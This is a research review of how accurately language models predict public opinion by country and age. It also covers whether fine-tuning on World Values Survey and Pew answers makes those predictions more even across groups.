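Some of the remaining distance is unavoidable because each model gave a single answer, which can't match a divided population. For example, if a group splits 60%, 30% and 10% across the three answers on a scale, even the best single answer leaves a distance of 0.25.

Gemini scored high, but it gave usable answers to only 79% of the questions under the prediction prompt, largely because it refused many, especially in Arabic.

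### Where the country's name helped least

With the prediction prompt, Jordan had the largest gain for every model except Claude. Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia also ranked high. Gains were smallest for Britain, French-speaking Canada and the United States. GPT-5.4 gained only 0.010, 0.018 and 0.025 for these three. Qwen3-235B moved further from the real answers for all three, with scores of −0.020, −0.030 and −0.012. About a quarter of its answers for these countries improved and about 40% got worse, often on trust, democracy and corruption.

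A gain measures improvement rather than accuracy, so this result can be consistent with the ranking by Jian and colleagues, even though it looks like the reverse. If a model's default answers already resemble British opinion, adding the word "Britain" can improve them little, whereas Jordanian opinion is far from the default and leaves much more room to improve. The model may still predict Jordanian opinion less accurately than British opinion afterwards. Larger gains for countries that started further away would narrow the gap between countries. Qwen3-235B's losses for the United States would also narrow it, but without improving predictions for any country.

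The models improved most on subjects where the differences between countries are well known. All four improved on religion. Trust in institutions was much harder to predict. GPT-5.4 predicted far more trust in India than Indians report, and it did not predict the unusually high level in China.

Wedgwood and colleagues also tested Jais-2-8B, a model built around Arabic. Under the prediction prompt, its answers for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco were further from the real ones than its own baseline, with an average score of −0.022. The four general models gained between 0.036 and 0.121 for the same countries. A focus on Arabic evidently isn't enough for accurate predictions, but Jais is also a small model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training text.

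For some small models, a country's name supplies nearly all the useful information in a respondent's description. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B, one of the nine models in the 59-country study, descriptions of respondents from the European Social Survey. When these stated only sex, age and birth year, the correlation between simulated and real national averages was −0.03 on a typical question. Adding the country raised it to 0.52, and adding further details didn't consistently improve the results. An average of the real answers from neighbouring countries was closer to the true national levels than any version of the simulation.

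More recent models can estimate a country's average opinion fairly well when given its name. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) used ten World Values Survey indicators to test GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash on 40 countries. It placed the answers on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to self-expression. The average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of this map. The models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's real position when the country wasn't named, and 0.15 to 0.24 units away when it was.

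The errors varied across countries in a different pattern from those in the 59-country study. They ranged from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five countries with the largest errors. Poverty and scarce internet access can't explain large errors for Japan. Outdated knowledge might explain some of the errors, because the models' placements best matched surveys that were on average 4.5 to 7.0 years older than the latest ones. Over the survey period, values had moved steadily in one direction in Thailand and Taiwan and had reversed direction in Japan and South Korea. But values in twelve other countries had also followed one of these two patterns, and the models placed most of those countries more accurately.

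## Age

A country's average hides differences between its generations. In tests from 2023 and 2024, language models' own answers were usually closer to younger people's values than to older people's, most clearly in the United States. Current models differ in which age group their answers are closer to. Fewer researchers have checked whether models also predict older people's answers less accurately than younger people's, and their results vary with the country and the prompt.

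### The lean towards younger people

In OpinionQA, an early test, people aged 65 and over were among the groups whose opinions the models matched worst. OpenAI had trained some of those models on human ratings of their output, and Santurkar and colleagues point out that almost none of the raters in OpenAI's published account of this method were 65 or over. But the raters can't fully explain the poor match, because models trained only on web text also matched older people's opinions poorly.

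Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024) studied age directly in *The Generation Gap*, using the World Values Survey. They tested six models: two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (they call the chat version ChatGPT), Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B, and Google's FLAN-T5-XXL and FLAN-UL2. Each model answered 249 questions in 13 categories, such as religious values and perceptions of corruption, without being assigned a persona.

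Small changes in a prompt can change a model's answer, so the researchers asked each question in eight ways, varying how they numbered the questions, wrote out the options and ordered the parts of the prompt. The eight versions produced conflicting answers on 56.3% of the questions, but on 95.5%, more than half of the answers were the same option or its immediate neighbours. The researchers used the average of the eight answers.

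For the human side, they averaged the answers of six age groups, from 18–24 to 65 and over, in each of 62 countries. In each category, a group's averages form a list of numbers, and so do the model's. The researchers put these lists on a common scale and condensed each into three scores with principal component analysis, a method that combines correlated answers while keeping as much of the variation as possible. The distance between the model $M$ and age group $i$ is then

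$$d_i = \sqrt{(x_M-x_i)^2+(y_M-y_i)^2+(z_M-z_i)^2}.$$

Next they ranked the six age groups in a country from the closest to the model (1) to the furthest (6), and fitted a straight line through the ranks. With $r_i$ as the rank of group $i$, the slope of the line is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{17.5}\sum_{i=1}^{6}(i-3.5)(r_i-3.5).$$

The slope is 1 if the distance grows with every step up in age, −1 if it shrinks with every step, and near 0 if there is no trend. If the distances rank 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 and 6 from the youngest group to the oldest, the slope is 0.94.

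Liu, Maturi and colleagues report that the models generally lean towards younger Americans. They publish a p-value for each model's slope in each category, and one can calculate the slope's size from it because six ranks allow only a limited set of slopes. The table gives the median size across the six models and marks a trend as clear if its p-value is below 0.1, the threshold the researchers used.

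| Value category (United States) | Models with a clear age trend, out of 6 | Median strength of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 6 | 1.00 |
| Ethical values | 6 | 1.00 |
| Political culture and regimes | 4 | 0.97 |
| Happiness and well-being | 5 | 0.94 |
| Religious values | 4 | 0.91 |
| Corruption | 5 | 0.83 |
| Migration | 4 | 0.80 |
| Social values and norms | 3 | 0.74 |
| Trust and organizations | 3 | 0.63 |
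| Political interest and participation | 2 | 0.60 |
| Science and technology | 1 | 0.49 |
| Economic values | 2 | 0.37 |
| Postmaterialism (e.g. free speech over stable prices) | 1 | 0.34 |

Of the 78 trends, 46 are clear, compared with about eight expected by chance. The p-values don't show a trend's direction. In the United States and China, most categories favoured the young, but happiness and well-being did not, so its strong trend should not be counted as a lean towards youth. The lean was less evident in Ethiopia and Nigeria, and the researchers left the reason for later work.

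These slopes show which age groups the model is closer to, but not how much closer. Suppose average answers to a question rise steadily from 3.0 among the youngest to 3.5 among the oldest, and the model's answer is 1. The slope is a perfect 1, yet the model is 2.0 points from the youngest and 2.5 from the oldest, so it represents neither. Liu, Maturi and colleagues found cases like this, in which ChatGPT's answer was far from every age group's. The p-values also treat the six ranks as independent, but opinion usually shifts gradually with age, so orderly rankings arise more easily than the p-values imply.

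### Current models lean in different directions

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) measured lean in ten recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. The researchers asked each model questions from the European Social Survey 20 times, again without a persona. They then scored how close its most common answer was to the answers of 50,116 people in 30 countries, on a scale from 0 to 1.

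Averaged over the ten models, the youngest and oldest generations both scored below the population as a whole. This average is misleading because whether young or old people are matched better depends mainly on the model. The lean towards youth is therefore no longer general, at least in Europe, although the survey, questions and measure all differ from those in *The Generation Gap*. Measuring directly how much the lean has shrunk would require running the same test on new models.

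Differences between other groups were more consistent. The models were closer to people with more education and to those living comfortably on their income. The gap between the two ends of the scale for coping on income was 0.0385. Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, the religious groups the models matched worst, and Swedes scored 0.090 higher than Bulgarians.

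### Stating an age in the prompt

The results so far concern lean. To test partiality, researchers have to name an age group in the prompt and compare the model's errors for young and old people.

As a first step in this direction, Liu, Maturi and colleagues added a sentence telling ChatGPT to suppose it was from the United States and within a given age range, then recalculated its distance from each age group. The distance did not improve in eight of the 13 categories. Judging by the survey's order of categories, it improved for trust, migration, science, religion and political culture, but not for security or ethical values, the two categories with the strongest age trends. The prompt did work on some individual questions. For instance, when given an older age range, ChatGPT reported getting news from the radio more often, as older Americans do.

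The researchers didn't test why the sentence did so little to correct ChatGPT's lean, but the size of the original errors may be part of the reason. They suspect that preference training gives models more extreme views than people hold. In the example above, where the model was 2.0 points from the youngest group and 2.5 from the oldest, age accounts for only half a point, and the rest of the error is common to everyone. The researchers also tried only one simple wording, which named both the country and the age, so the two effects can't be separated. Most importantly, they report only how much the distances changed, so the test doesn't show whether ChatGPT was still further from older people's values.

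*Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) fills this gap for three newer models. It uses a 2022 survey of France, Italy, Poland and Sweden that scores loneliness from 3 to 9. In all four countries, people aged 18 to 34 were lonelier than those aged 65 and over, by 0.89 to 1.30 points. The researchers prompted each model in two ways. In role-play, the model answered as one adult of a given age and country, 50 times for each of three wordings. In direct estimation, it estimated the distribution of scores for the whole age group.

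The table shows how far the models' average scores were from the real ones. Each figure is the mean of the absolute errors in the four countries, calculated from the study's group averages.

| Model | Role-play, 18–34 | Role-play, 65+ | Direct estimate, 18–34 | Direct estimate, 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

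In role-play, Mistral and GPT-5.6 Terra were far less accurate for older people, whom they portrayed as much lonelier than they really are. Both models clearly reversed the real age gap in loneliness in Italy and Poland, and Mistral also did so in France. But when Terra was asked to estimate the distribution directly, its averages for older people were nearly correct, and its errors were larger for the young. The uneven accuracy in role-play therefore can't come simply from missing knowledge about older people.

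Stating an age in role-play raised the average error for Mistral in all four countries and for Terra in two, but lowered it for DeepSeek in all four. A prompt without an age gets one answer for both age groups, so its average error can't be less than half the real gap between them. The error for role-play with an age fell below that minimum in only one of 12 combinations of model and country, while the error for direct estimation did so in 11. The errors fit the stereotype of the lonely pensioner, though Li and colleagues say their design can't confirm that the stereotype caused them. The wording of the prompt also affected the results. Terra's age gap for Sweden ranged from −1.70 to 0.90 across the three versions.

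Loneliness is an experience rather than a value, so these errors may not carry over to opinions. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) studied opinions and personal circumstances in the United States. They gave eleven open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, eight of a respondent's survey answers and up to 15 demographic facts, and had them predict the respondent's other answers. They then compared the predictions with real differences of at least 5 percentage points between groups. In a Pew survey on economic inequality, the models got the direction wrong for about one in five of the age differences that appeared clearly in their predictions, compared with one in nine for all traits together. Across all traits, the median model's predicted differences were only about a fifth as large as the real ones.

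To find out where the models' group differences come from, they also gave each respondent's prompt the demographic profile of someone else, chosen at random. The median model reproduced 36% of the real group differences when predictions were sorted by the profile in the prompt, but 12% when they were sorted by the respondents' actual traits. The predicted differences therefore came mostly from the profile, even when the prompt included eight of the person's own answers. With correct profiles, the median model reproduced 76% of the group differences in circumstances such as savings and debts, but only 22% of those in attitudes. This is another reason why adding an age does little to improve predictions of values.

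The Pew Research Center's own experiment seems to contradict this. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) reports that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. The difference in methods probably explains much of the conflict. Pew drew a single answer for each simulated person, whereas Wang, Shan and Ku used the probabilities of all the answers. If a model gives one of two answers a probability of 55% for the young and 45% for the old, the probabilities differ by ten percentage points. But if the model always outputs the more likely answer, all the simulated young people will give one answer and all the old people the other.

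In *Emulating Public Opinion*, González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025) compared 189,696 simulated profiles with a Chilean opinion survey and found the closest match for people aged 45 to 59, rather than for the youngest group. Jiang and colleagues tested ten models on individuals worldwide and found that predictions were less uneven by age than by country or income.

### Age, education, religion and birth cohort

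A gap in accuracy between age groups can come entirely from another difference between them, such as education. Suppose a model correctly predicts 70% of the answers of people with a degree and 60% of the answers of people without one, whatever their age. If 60% of younger people and 20% of older people have degrees, the model will be right 66% of the time for younger people and 62% for older people. The model is less accurate for older people, but only because fewer of them have degrees, so training it on more answers from older graduates wouldn't close the gap.

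The age gaps in these studies may partly reflect other traits, such as education and religion. Every model in OpinionQA matched people over 65 poorly, but also widowed people and those who often attend religious services, and these three groups overlap. *The Generation Gap* compares age groups within countries without adjusting for education or religion. Wightman and colleagues put all their demographic traits into one statistical model, but they report only how much the traits explain together. They don't report how much of the generation gap remains among people with the same education and religion. Removing a trait from the data doesn't remove its influence. When Wang, Shan and Ku left religion out of the profiles, a simple statistical model trained on survey answers still recovered half of the differences between religious groups from the other information.

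Wightman and colleagues found that the models were closer both to the heaviest internet users and to the people who spent the least time online. This only partly supports internet use as an explanation for a lean towards youth, which could arise because people who spend more time online probably write more of the training text. The result is tentative because over a fifth of respondents had no data on internet use.

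Birth cohort is harder to separate from age. A 70-year-old in 2022 grew up in different conditions from a 70-year-old in 1992. In a single survey, everyone of a given age belongs to the same cohort, so researchers cannot tell from that survey alone whether a model misjudges old age or a particular generation. The difference could matter because language models' training text includes decades of writing about "the elderly", much of it about people who have since died. Daryani and colleagues found that models' placements of countries best match surveys several years old, which suggests that outdated information does affect predictions. Researchers could test this for age by following the same cohorts through successive waves of the World Values Survey or of the European Social Survey, which has run since 2002.

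### Small samples of older people

The loneliness survey included only 98 Poles aged 65 and over. Surveys give some respondents more weight than others to correct for groups that are hard to reach, and this reduces the information in a sample. If respondent $i$ has weight $w_i$, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For the older Poles it was 70. The estimated age gap in Poland was −1.10 (95% confidence interval −1.63 to −0.57). Mistral's gap of 1.37 is clearly wrong, but a survey of this size can't show whether a model with a gap of −0.8 is more accurate than one with a gap of −1.2.

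How a survey recruits people can matter as much as how many it recruits. Li and colleagues' main survey recruited people at random and interviewed those without internet access by telephone. They also had a second sample from the same countries, drawn from online panels that people choose to join. The French age gap was −1.00 in the main sample and −0.52 in the second. For two of the three models, switching samples changed whether role-play or direct estimation came closer to the French gap.

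The same difficulty affects the World Values Survey. If a tenth of a national sample of 1,200 is over 65, an answer chosen by half of those 120 people has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, compared with about three for the whole sample. Sampling error makes even a perfect model look less accurate than it is, though only slightly for older people in Suh and colleagues' American data, which includes many of them. In countries with young populations, researchers may have to combine several waves or use wider age bands, but a single band for everyone over 65 already groups people born thirty years apart.

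## Training one model on answers from every continent

The models discussed so far predicted people's values using only what they had learned in their makers' training. Jiang and colleagues also trained a model on World Values Survey answers from every inhabited continent. Its accuracy in predicting individuals' answers rose from 46.2% to 67.7%, and its Value Inequity Index fell by a quarter. The researchers credit the more even accuracy to the diversity of the training data. That may be right, but they did not report the index for a model given the same amount of training on people from fewer places.

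### How the training examples work

The researchers started from Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and called the trained versions IndieValueReasoners. Each training example combines 50 to 200 of one respondent's statements with the candidate answers to a further question and the answer the respondent chose. A shortened, invented example might look like this:

- Known statements: "Family is very important in my life", "I don't trust people I meet for the first time", and 48 to 198 more
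- Candidates: "I feel very secure these days", "I feel quite secure these days", "I don't feel very secure these days", "I don't feel at all secure these days"
- Correct choice: "I feel quite secure these days"

The usual training penalty for an example is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the person's real answer. If 70% of the people with the same known statements say they feel quite secure, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 70%. The accuracy test uses only the model's top answer, so it doesn't measure how well the model predicts the other 30%.

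The researchers wrote the examples in four ways by combining two choices. The candidates either keep every gradation of opinion (the fine format) or merge answers on the same side (the coarse format), and each example includes either exactly 200 known statements or a random number from 50 to 200. The largest training set has 1,600 examples for each of the 253 questions, or 404,800 in all.

It is less clear how many people these examples represent. Jiang and colleagues say the largest set covers 1,600 individuals per question, but they give only 200 per question in their list of limitations. The smaller set of 800 examples has 200 in each of the four formats. If the same 200 people appear in all four formats, 1,600 examples would represent 400 people.

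The model was tested on people it had not seen in training, but its training examples cover all 253 questions, including those in the test, so it could learn from other people how common each answer is. The off-the-shelf models did not have this advantage. The results therefore show how well the model predicts new people's answers to questions it was trained on, and a survey designer can't rely on them to pilot a new question.

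### Accuracy after training

The table compares the trained models with untrained ones and with simple statistical rules. The models received 200 statements about each person unless otherwise noted.

| Method | Coarse format (%) | Fine format (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 45.4 | 27.9 | 36.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 54.3 | 38.0 | 46.2 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 63.5 | 35.6 | 49.5 |
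| GPT-4o, untrained, demographics only | 60.3 | 40.7 | 50.5 |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0 | 48.7 | 56.8 |
| Vote among similar people, pool of 1,600 | 70.4 | 54.4 | 62.4 |
| Vote among similar people, full pool | 73.7 | 59.5 | 66.6 |
| Trained model, 800 examples per question | 74.3 | 60.2 | 67.3 |
| Trained model, 1,600 examples per question | 74.7 | 60.6 | 67.7 |

Training raised average accuracy by 21.5 points, which Jiang and colleagues also report as a 46.6% improvement over the starting accuracy. Always choosing the world's most common answer scores 10.7 points above the untrained model, so a simple tally would provide about half of the gain. The other 10.8 points are better evidence that the model uses information about the person.

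The vote among similar people is a harder test. For each test respondent, it finds the people in the pool who share the most known statements with that respondent and predicts the answer most of them gave. It uses no language model, but with a pool of about 92,000 people it came within 1.1 points of the best trained model.

With a random pool of 1,600 people, the vote fell to 62.4%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the language model needs much less data than the vote. The comparison is fair for any single question, since the model trained on at most 1,600 people's answers to it. But if the researchers drew a new random sample for every question, the training data as a whole would include nearly 99% of the full pool, or about two thirds if each sample had only 400 people. The vote with the small pool drew on only 1,600 people in total. Part of the model's advantage may therefore come from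 learning from far more people and applying what it learned on one question to another.

Language models that haven't been trained on survey answers tend to predict them less accurately than simple statistical methods do. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared four language models with a lookup based on people's demographics. On individual answers to the World Values Survey, the models were 13.9 to 21.8 percentage points less accurate than the lookup when they had to give a single answer. One version of Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, was right 17.0% of the time, against 38.8% for the lookup. All four models also did worse than statistical models trained on survey answers. So the large gain from training Llama-3.1-8B partly reflects how poorly it predicted answers before training.

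### Two starting accuracies for the same model

The paper gives two accuracies for the untrained Llama-3.1-8B on the coarse format, 58.2% in the comparison of ten models and 54.3% in the comparison with the trained models. Its account of the training results doesn't explain the difference. The cause could be a different prompt or a different version of the model, since Meta released Llama-3.1-8B both as a plain text predictor and as a chatbot with further training.

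On this format, the gain is 20.4 points from the lower starting figure and 16.5 from the higher one. The results for separate groups probably use the higher figure. Accuracy rose by 18.2 points for South Americans, 14.4 for North Americans and 12.5 for people in Oceania. These gains fall on both sides of 16.5, as one would expect if that were the average. If the average were 20.4, even South Americans, whom the untrained model predicted worst, would have gained less than average. The trained model is far more accurate than either starting figure, so accuracy improved whichever one is used.

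### Which examples taught the model most

Training on fine-grained answers helped with both formats, but training on merged answers helped only with the coarse one. A model trained only on fine-grained answers scored 73.3% on the coarse format and 59.9% on the fine one. A model trained only on merged answers scored 73.6% on the coarse format but 44.1% on the fine one, which is worse than always choosing the world's most common answer. This makes sense because a fine-grained answer such as "quite secure" shows both which side someone is on and how strong their opinion is, while a merged answer shows only the side.

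The number of known statements used in training also mattered. A model trained only on sets of 200 did poorly with fewer, and one trained only on sets of 50 made little use of additional statements. Training on sets of random size, from 50 to 200, worked better across the whole range. This is the more useful result for a personalized assistant, since few users will provide 200 facts about their values.

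Jiang and colleagues also trained models on demographic descriptions, such as "I'm 25-34 years old", instead of statements about values. Each model below had 800 training examples per question, and the scores are for the coarse format.

| Trained on | Tested with value statements (%) | Tested with demographics (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 63.8 | 67.4 | 65.6 |
| Value statements only | 73.5 | 62.8 | 68.1 |
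| Half of each | 73.7 | 68.0 | 70.9 |

A model trained on one kind of description did badly with the other. In both cases its accuracy fell below 65.0%, the score for always choosing the world's most common answer, even though its training had included answers to the same questions. Training on a mix of the two kinds solved this. The mixed model saw half as many examples of each kind, yet it was slightly more accurate than each specialized model on that model's own kind of description. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of information reinforce each other.

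These scores also help show how much demographics reveal about an individual. The untrained GPT-4o did only slightly better with 200 value statements than with demographics, either because the statements contained little extra information or because GPT-4o used them badly. The mixed model's accuracy was 5.7 points higher with statements than with demographics, so GPT-4o had evidently failed to use much of the information in the statements.

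With demographics alone, even the mixed model was only about 3 points more accurate than always guessing the world's most common answer. Most persona experiments give the model nothing but demographics, so researchers who use such a model this way can expect an accuracy near 68% on the coarse format, rather than the 74.7% that the best model reached with 200 statements.

### Evenness before and after training

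The Value Inequity Index fell from 2.97 to 2.22. Lower figures mean more even accuracy. The table gives the average and five of the dimensions that go into it.

| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 5.55 | 3.31 | −40 |
| Income | 4.05 | 2.83 | −30 |
| Age | 2.33 | 1.64 | −30 |
| Country | 3.47 | 3.03 | −13 |
| Citizenship | 2.44 | 3.51 | +44 |
| Average over all dimensions | 2.97 | 2.22 | −25 |

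The improvement came without making the model worse for the groups it had predicted best. Its predictions improved by 12.5 points for people in Oceania and by 18.2 points for South Americans, which shifted the difference between the two groups by 5.7 points in the South Americans' favour.

Could the index have fallen simply because accuracy rose? Chance variation does shrink as accuracy moves away from 50%. If $p$ is the share of correct predictions and a group's score rests on $n$ independent predictions, chance typically moves the score by $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Going from 58.2% to 74.7% reduces this to

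$$\frac{\sqrt{0.747 \times 0.253}}{\sqrt{0.582 \times 0.418}} \approx 0.88$$

of its earlier size. Even if all the unevenness had been due to chance, the index would have fallen by only about 12%, so the rest of the decline needs another explanation.

The large improvement by continent is less reliable than it looks. A continent's accuracy is roughly the average of its countries' accuracies, and averaging usually makes scores more alike. Yet before training, the index was higher for continents than for countries. This can happen when a continent with few countries has an unusually high or low score, because the index counts every continent equally. Oceania is the obvious candidate, since New Zealand is its only country in this dataset.

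The test may also have included very few New Zealanders, only about nine if the researchers drew the 800 respondents at random. With 117 predictions per person, chance alone would typically move their average by about 1.5 points before training and 1.3 after. Yet they would count for as much in the continent index as all the test respondents from Asia. The decline of only 13% by country may be a better guide to how much training reduced geographical differences, because no single country has so much influence on that figure.

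Citizenship is the clear exception to the general improvement, with the gap between groups widening from about 4.9 to 7.0 points. If the groups are citizens of the country they live in and everyone else, the second group is probably small, since most respondents are presumably citizens. If it had 20 people, chance would typically move its score by about one point in each test, which could explain part of the increase. The wider gap could also be a real side effect of the training, because a model that learns what people in a country usually answer may do less well on residents who grew up elsewhere.

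These figures are all for a model given 200 of each person's answers. They don't show whether training also makes predictions from a short persona more even. With so many answers, the model can rely less on what it has learned about a person's country or income group, so its accuracy could be more even here than in the persona tasks.

### Models trained on one continent

Jiang and colleagues trained six more models, each on answers from a single continent, and tested each one on people from all six continents. This experiment came closest to testing the effect of diversity itself.

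The models trained on answers from Europe, North America and Asia were each the most accurate of the six for their own continent. The South American model came second to the North American one in predicting South Americans, and the African model came second to the European one in predicting Africans. Jiang and colleagues link these two results to geographical closeness and the influence neighbouring continents have on each other.

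How the researchers defined the continents may be enough to explain the result for South America. Mexico, Guatemala and Nicaragua took part in the same wave of the survey, and geographers usually place all three in North America. If the researchers did too, the North American model trained on many Spanish-speaking people from mainly Catholic countries. The European model's success in Africa is harder to explain. The survey covers many more countries in Europe than in Africa, so the European training data may have been larger or more varied.

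Oceania reversed the general pattern. Every model except the African one predicted its people's answers well, but the model trained on those answers did poorly everywhere except Oceania and North America. Jiang and colleagues attribute both results to the New Zealand sample, whose answers were more alike than those from any other continent. Such answers are easy to predict but give a model few examples of how people elsewhere differ.

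The model trained on the whole world matched or beat the continental models on every continent. Jiang and colleagues found no sign, at the level of continents, that training on many populations at once hurts predictions by blurring the differences between them. Asians, for example, were not better served by a model trained only on Asians.

The global model's better results can be credited to more diverse data only if the training sets were otherwise equal, and the account of the experiment doesn't give their sizes. If the largest global set really had 1,600 different people per question, the other sets can't all have matched it, because the survey has only 1,053 New Zealanders, according to the separate 59-country study by Jian, Mou and colleagues. Even with equal numbers of examples, the Oceania set would draw on the same thousand or so people across the 253 questions, while the global set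 could draw on tens of thousands.

The number of examples alone is unlikely to explain large differences. When Jiang and colleagues doubled the global training set from 800 to 1,600 examples per question, average accuracy rose by only 0.4 points. The number of different people is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the researchers did not vary it separately from the number of countries.

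A model trained on one continent's answers can also predict answers from that continent well without learning much about how individuals there differ. Suppose 80% of Europeans and 40% of Africans accept divorce. A model that learns from Europeans to predict acceptance every time will be right for 80% of Europeans but only 40% of Africans. To check for this, one would compare each model's accuracy with the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer on its continent.

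*Population Fidelity* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on data from one country, either Germany or Mexico, with a simple baseline. The models predicted the survey answers of each demographic subgroup, while the baseline predicted the centre of the survey's answers for every subgroup. The models trained on German data beat the baseline for Germany in none of 48 comparisons, and those trained on Mexican data beat it for Mexico in one of 48. Across all countries and conditions, the models beat the baseline on 157 of 4,440 subgroup scores, or 3.5%.

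Much of the models' accuracy therefore came from being close to the average opinion, even in the country that had supplied their training data. The task differs from predicting individuals with the help of 200 answers, where the model trained by Jiang and colleagues was clearly more accurate than guessing the most common answer worldwide. Still, a narrowly trained model's failures may not all come from its narrow data, since it can also fail to learn the differences between groups that are present in that data.

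### Did the diversity of the data make the model more even?

Jiang and colleagues conclude that training on "diverse, globally representative data" reduces the partiality of the off-the-shelf model. The index partly supports this, since the model was more even after training on diverse data. However, the training also taught it the format of the task, the 253 questions and the most common answers to them. A model could learn the format, and some idea of which answers are rare everywhere, from any country's respondents.

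These other lessons could make accuracy more even by themselves. Suppose the untrained model often predicts that religion is unimportant to people, which is wrong for most people in South America and Africa but right for many in New Zealand. Training only on Brazilian answers would correct this error and make accuracy more even across continents. But it could also introduce errors about countries where few people are religious. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to calculate the index for a model trained only on Brazilians' answers.

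The results suggest that training a model on answers from only one continent would make its accuracy less even. Most of the single-continent models did comparatively well on their own continent, and the model with the most uniform training set did worst on other continents. But ranking the models on each continent doesn't show how much any one model's accuracy varies between continents. The European model, which did best on both Europeans and Africans, might be quite even.

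A clean test would train several models on the same number of examples, from the same number of people answering the same questions, and vary only the number of countries, from one to perhaps sixty. If the index fell steadily as countries were added, diversity would be the cause. If it fell just as far with only one or two countries, most of the benefit would come from learning the task. Repeating the test with different countries would show whether the choice of countries matters more than the number.

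A model can also predict different groups' values more evenly without training on diverse survey answers. Llama-3.1-70B, without this training, had an index of 1.94, lower than the survey-trained 8-billion-parameter model's 2.22. Both models belong to the same family, so something about the larger model's size or original training must have made it more even than the small one was before survey training. Size alone doesn't guarantee this, since the similarly large Qwen2-72B was the least even of the ten models. Jiang and colleagues trained only the small model, so it is unknown whether the same survey answers would make Llama-3.1-70B more even still.

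For most purposes, the trained small model would still be the better choice. None of six scores can be more than $\sqrt{5}$ standard deviations from their mean, so with a standard deviation of 3.31, the worst-predicted continent can be at most 7.4 points below the mean of the continents. If that mean is close to the model's overall accuracy of 74.7%, its predictions are at least 67% accurate for every continent. Llama-3.1-70B averages 63.7%, so its lower index mostly means that its more frequent errors are spread more evenly across continents.

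The training data may also not be fully "representative". If the researchers drew respondents at random from the whole pool, each country's share would depend on how many people its survey team interviewed. Canadians would then appear more than three times as often as Iraqis, even though Iraq has a larger population and Iraqis' answers are harder for off-the-shelf models to predict.

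## Equal training for every group, or extra training for the worst predicted

Researchers who train a model on survey answers must decide how many examples each group contributes. Suh and colleagues used the same number for each of 22 American groups, and their models became more accurate for all of them. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) instead trained each model only on the five kinds of people it had predicted worst. One model improved for those people but became much less accurate for elderly Chinese people. Another became less accurate even for the people in its training data.

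### The SubPOP dataset

Suh and colleagues collected 3,362 survey questions in a dataset called SubPOP. They trained models on the 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel and tested them on the other 133, from the General Social Survey. They also tested the models on about 500 contentious Pew questions from OpinionQA, after checking for duplicates. The models therefore had to predict answers to questions they had not seen in training, which is a harder test than the one Jiang and colleagues gave their global model.

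The 22 groups cover region, education, sex, race, income, party, ideology and religion. Each group contributes one example per question, its response distribution, for about 70,000 examples in all. Hindus contributed as many examples as white people, even though they made up 0.9% of respondents in one of the surveys and white people made up 66.1%. But in a survey of 10,000 people, the Hindu figures would come from 90 respondents and the white figures from more than 6,600, so the model would learn from much noisier figures about Hindus.

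### Training on shares instead of top answers

The training penalty is the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_i h_i \ln\frac{h_i}{m_i},$$

where $h_i$ is the share of the group that chose answer $i$ and $m_i$ is the probability the model gives it. The penalty is zero only if the two distributions match. The human shares weight the terms, which is why missing a popular answer costs the most. The reverse divergence swaps $h$ and $m$, so the model's own probabilities become the weights and it can ignore a minority answer at little cost.

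A simpler method is to train on each group's most common answer, with the penalty $-\ln m_{\text{top}}$. The table compares the two penalties for a group whose members split 60%, 30% and 10% among three answers.

| Model's prediction | Penalty when training on shares | Penalty when training on the top answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0 | 0.51 |
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 90%, 9%, 1% | 0.35 | 0.11 |

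Training on the top answer penalizes the perfect prediction most and pushes the model towards a group in which everyone agrees.

On OpinionQA, training on the shares improved Llama-2-7B's predictions about seven times as much as training on top answers. The average Wasserstein distance between the model's predictions and the real answers was 0.173 before training, 0.163 after training on top answers, and 0.106 after training on the shares. Both methods used the same questions and divided the training equally among groups.

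Suh and colleagues also tried repeating each answer in proportion to its popularity, as if training on individual respondents. With 100 copies per question, the distance was 0.107, almost the same as when they trained on the shares. This makes sense because the usual penalty on individuals' answers is also lowest when the model's probabilities match the real shares.

### Accuracy after equal training

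Suh and colleagues trained four models from 2023 and 2024. The table shows the average distance on OpinionQA, using the best prompt for each untrained model.

| Model | Untrained | Trained | Fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 39 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 37 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 32 |

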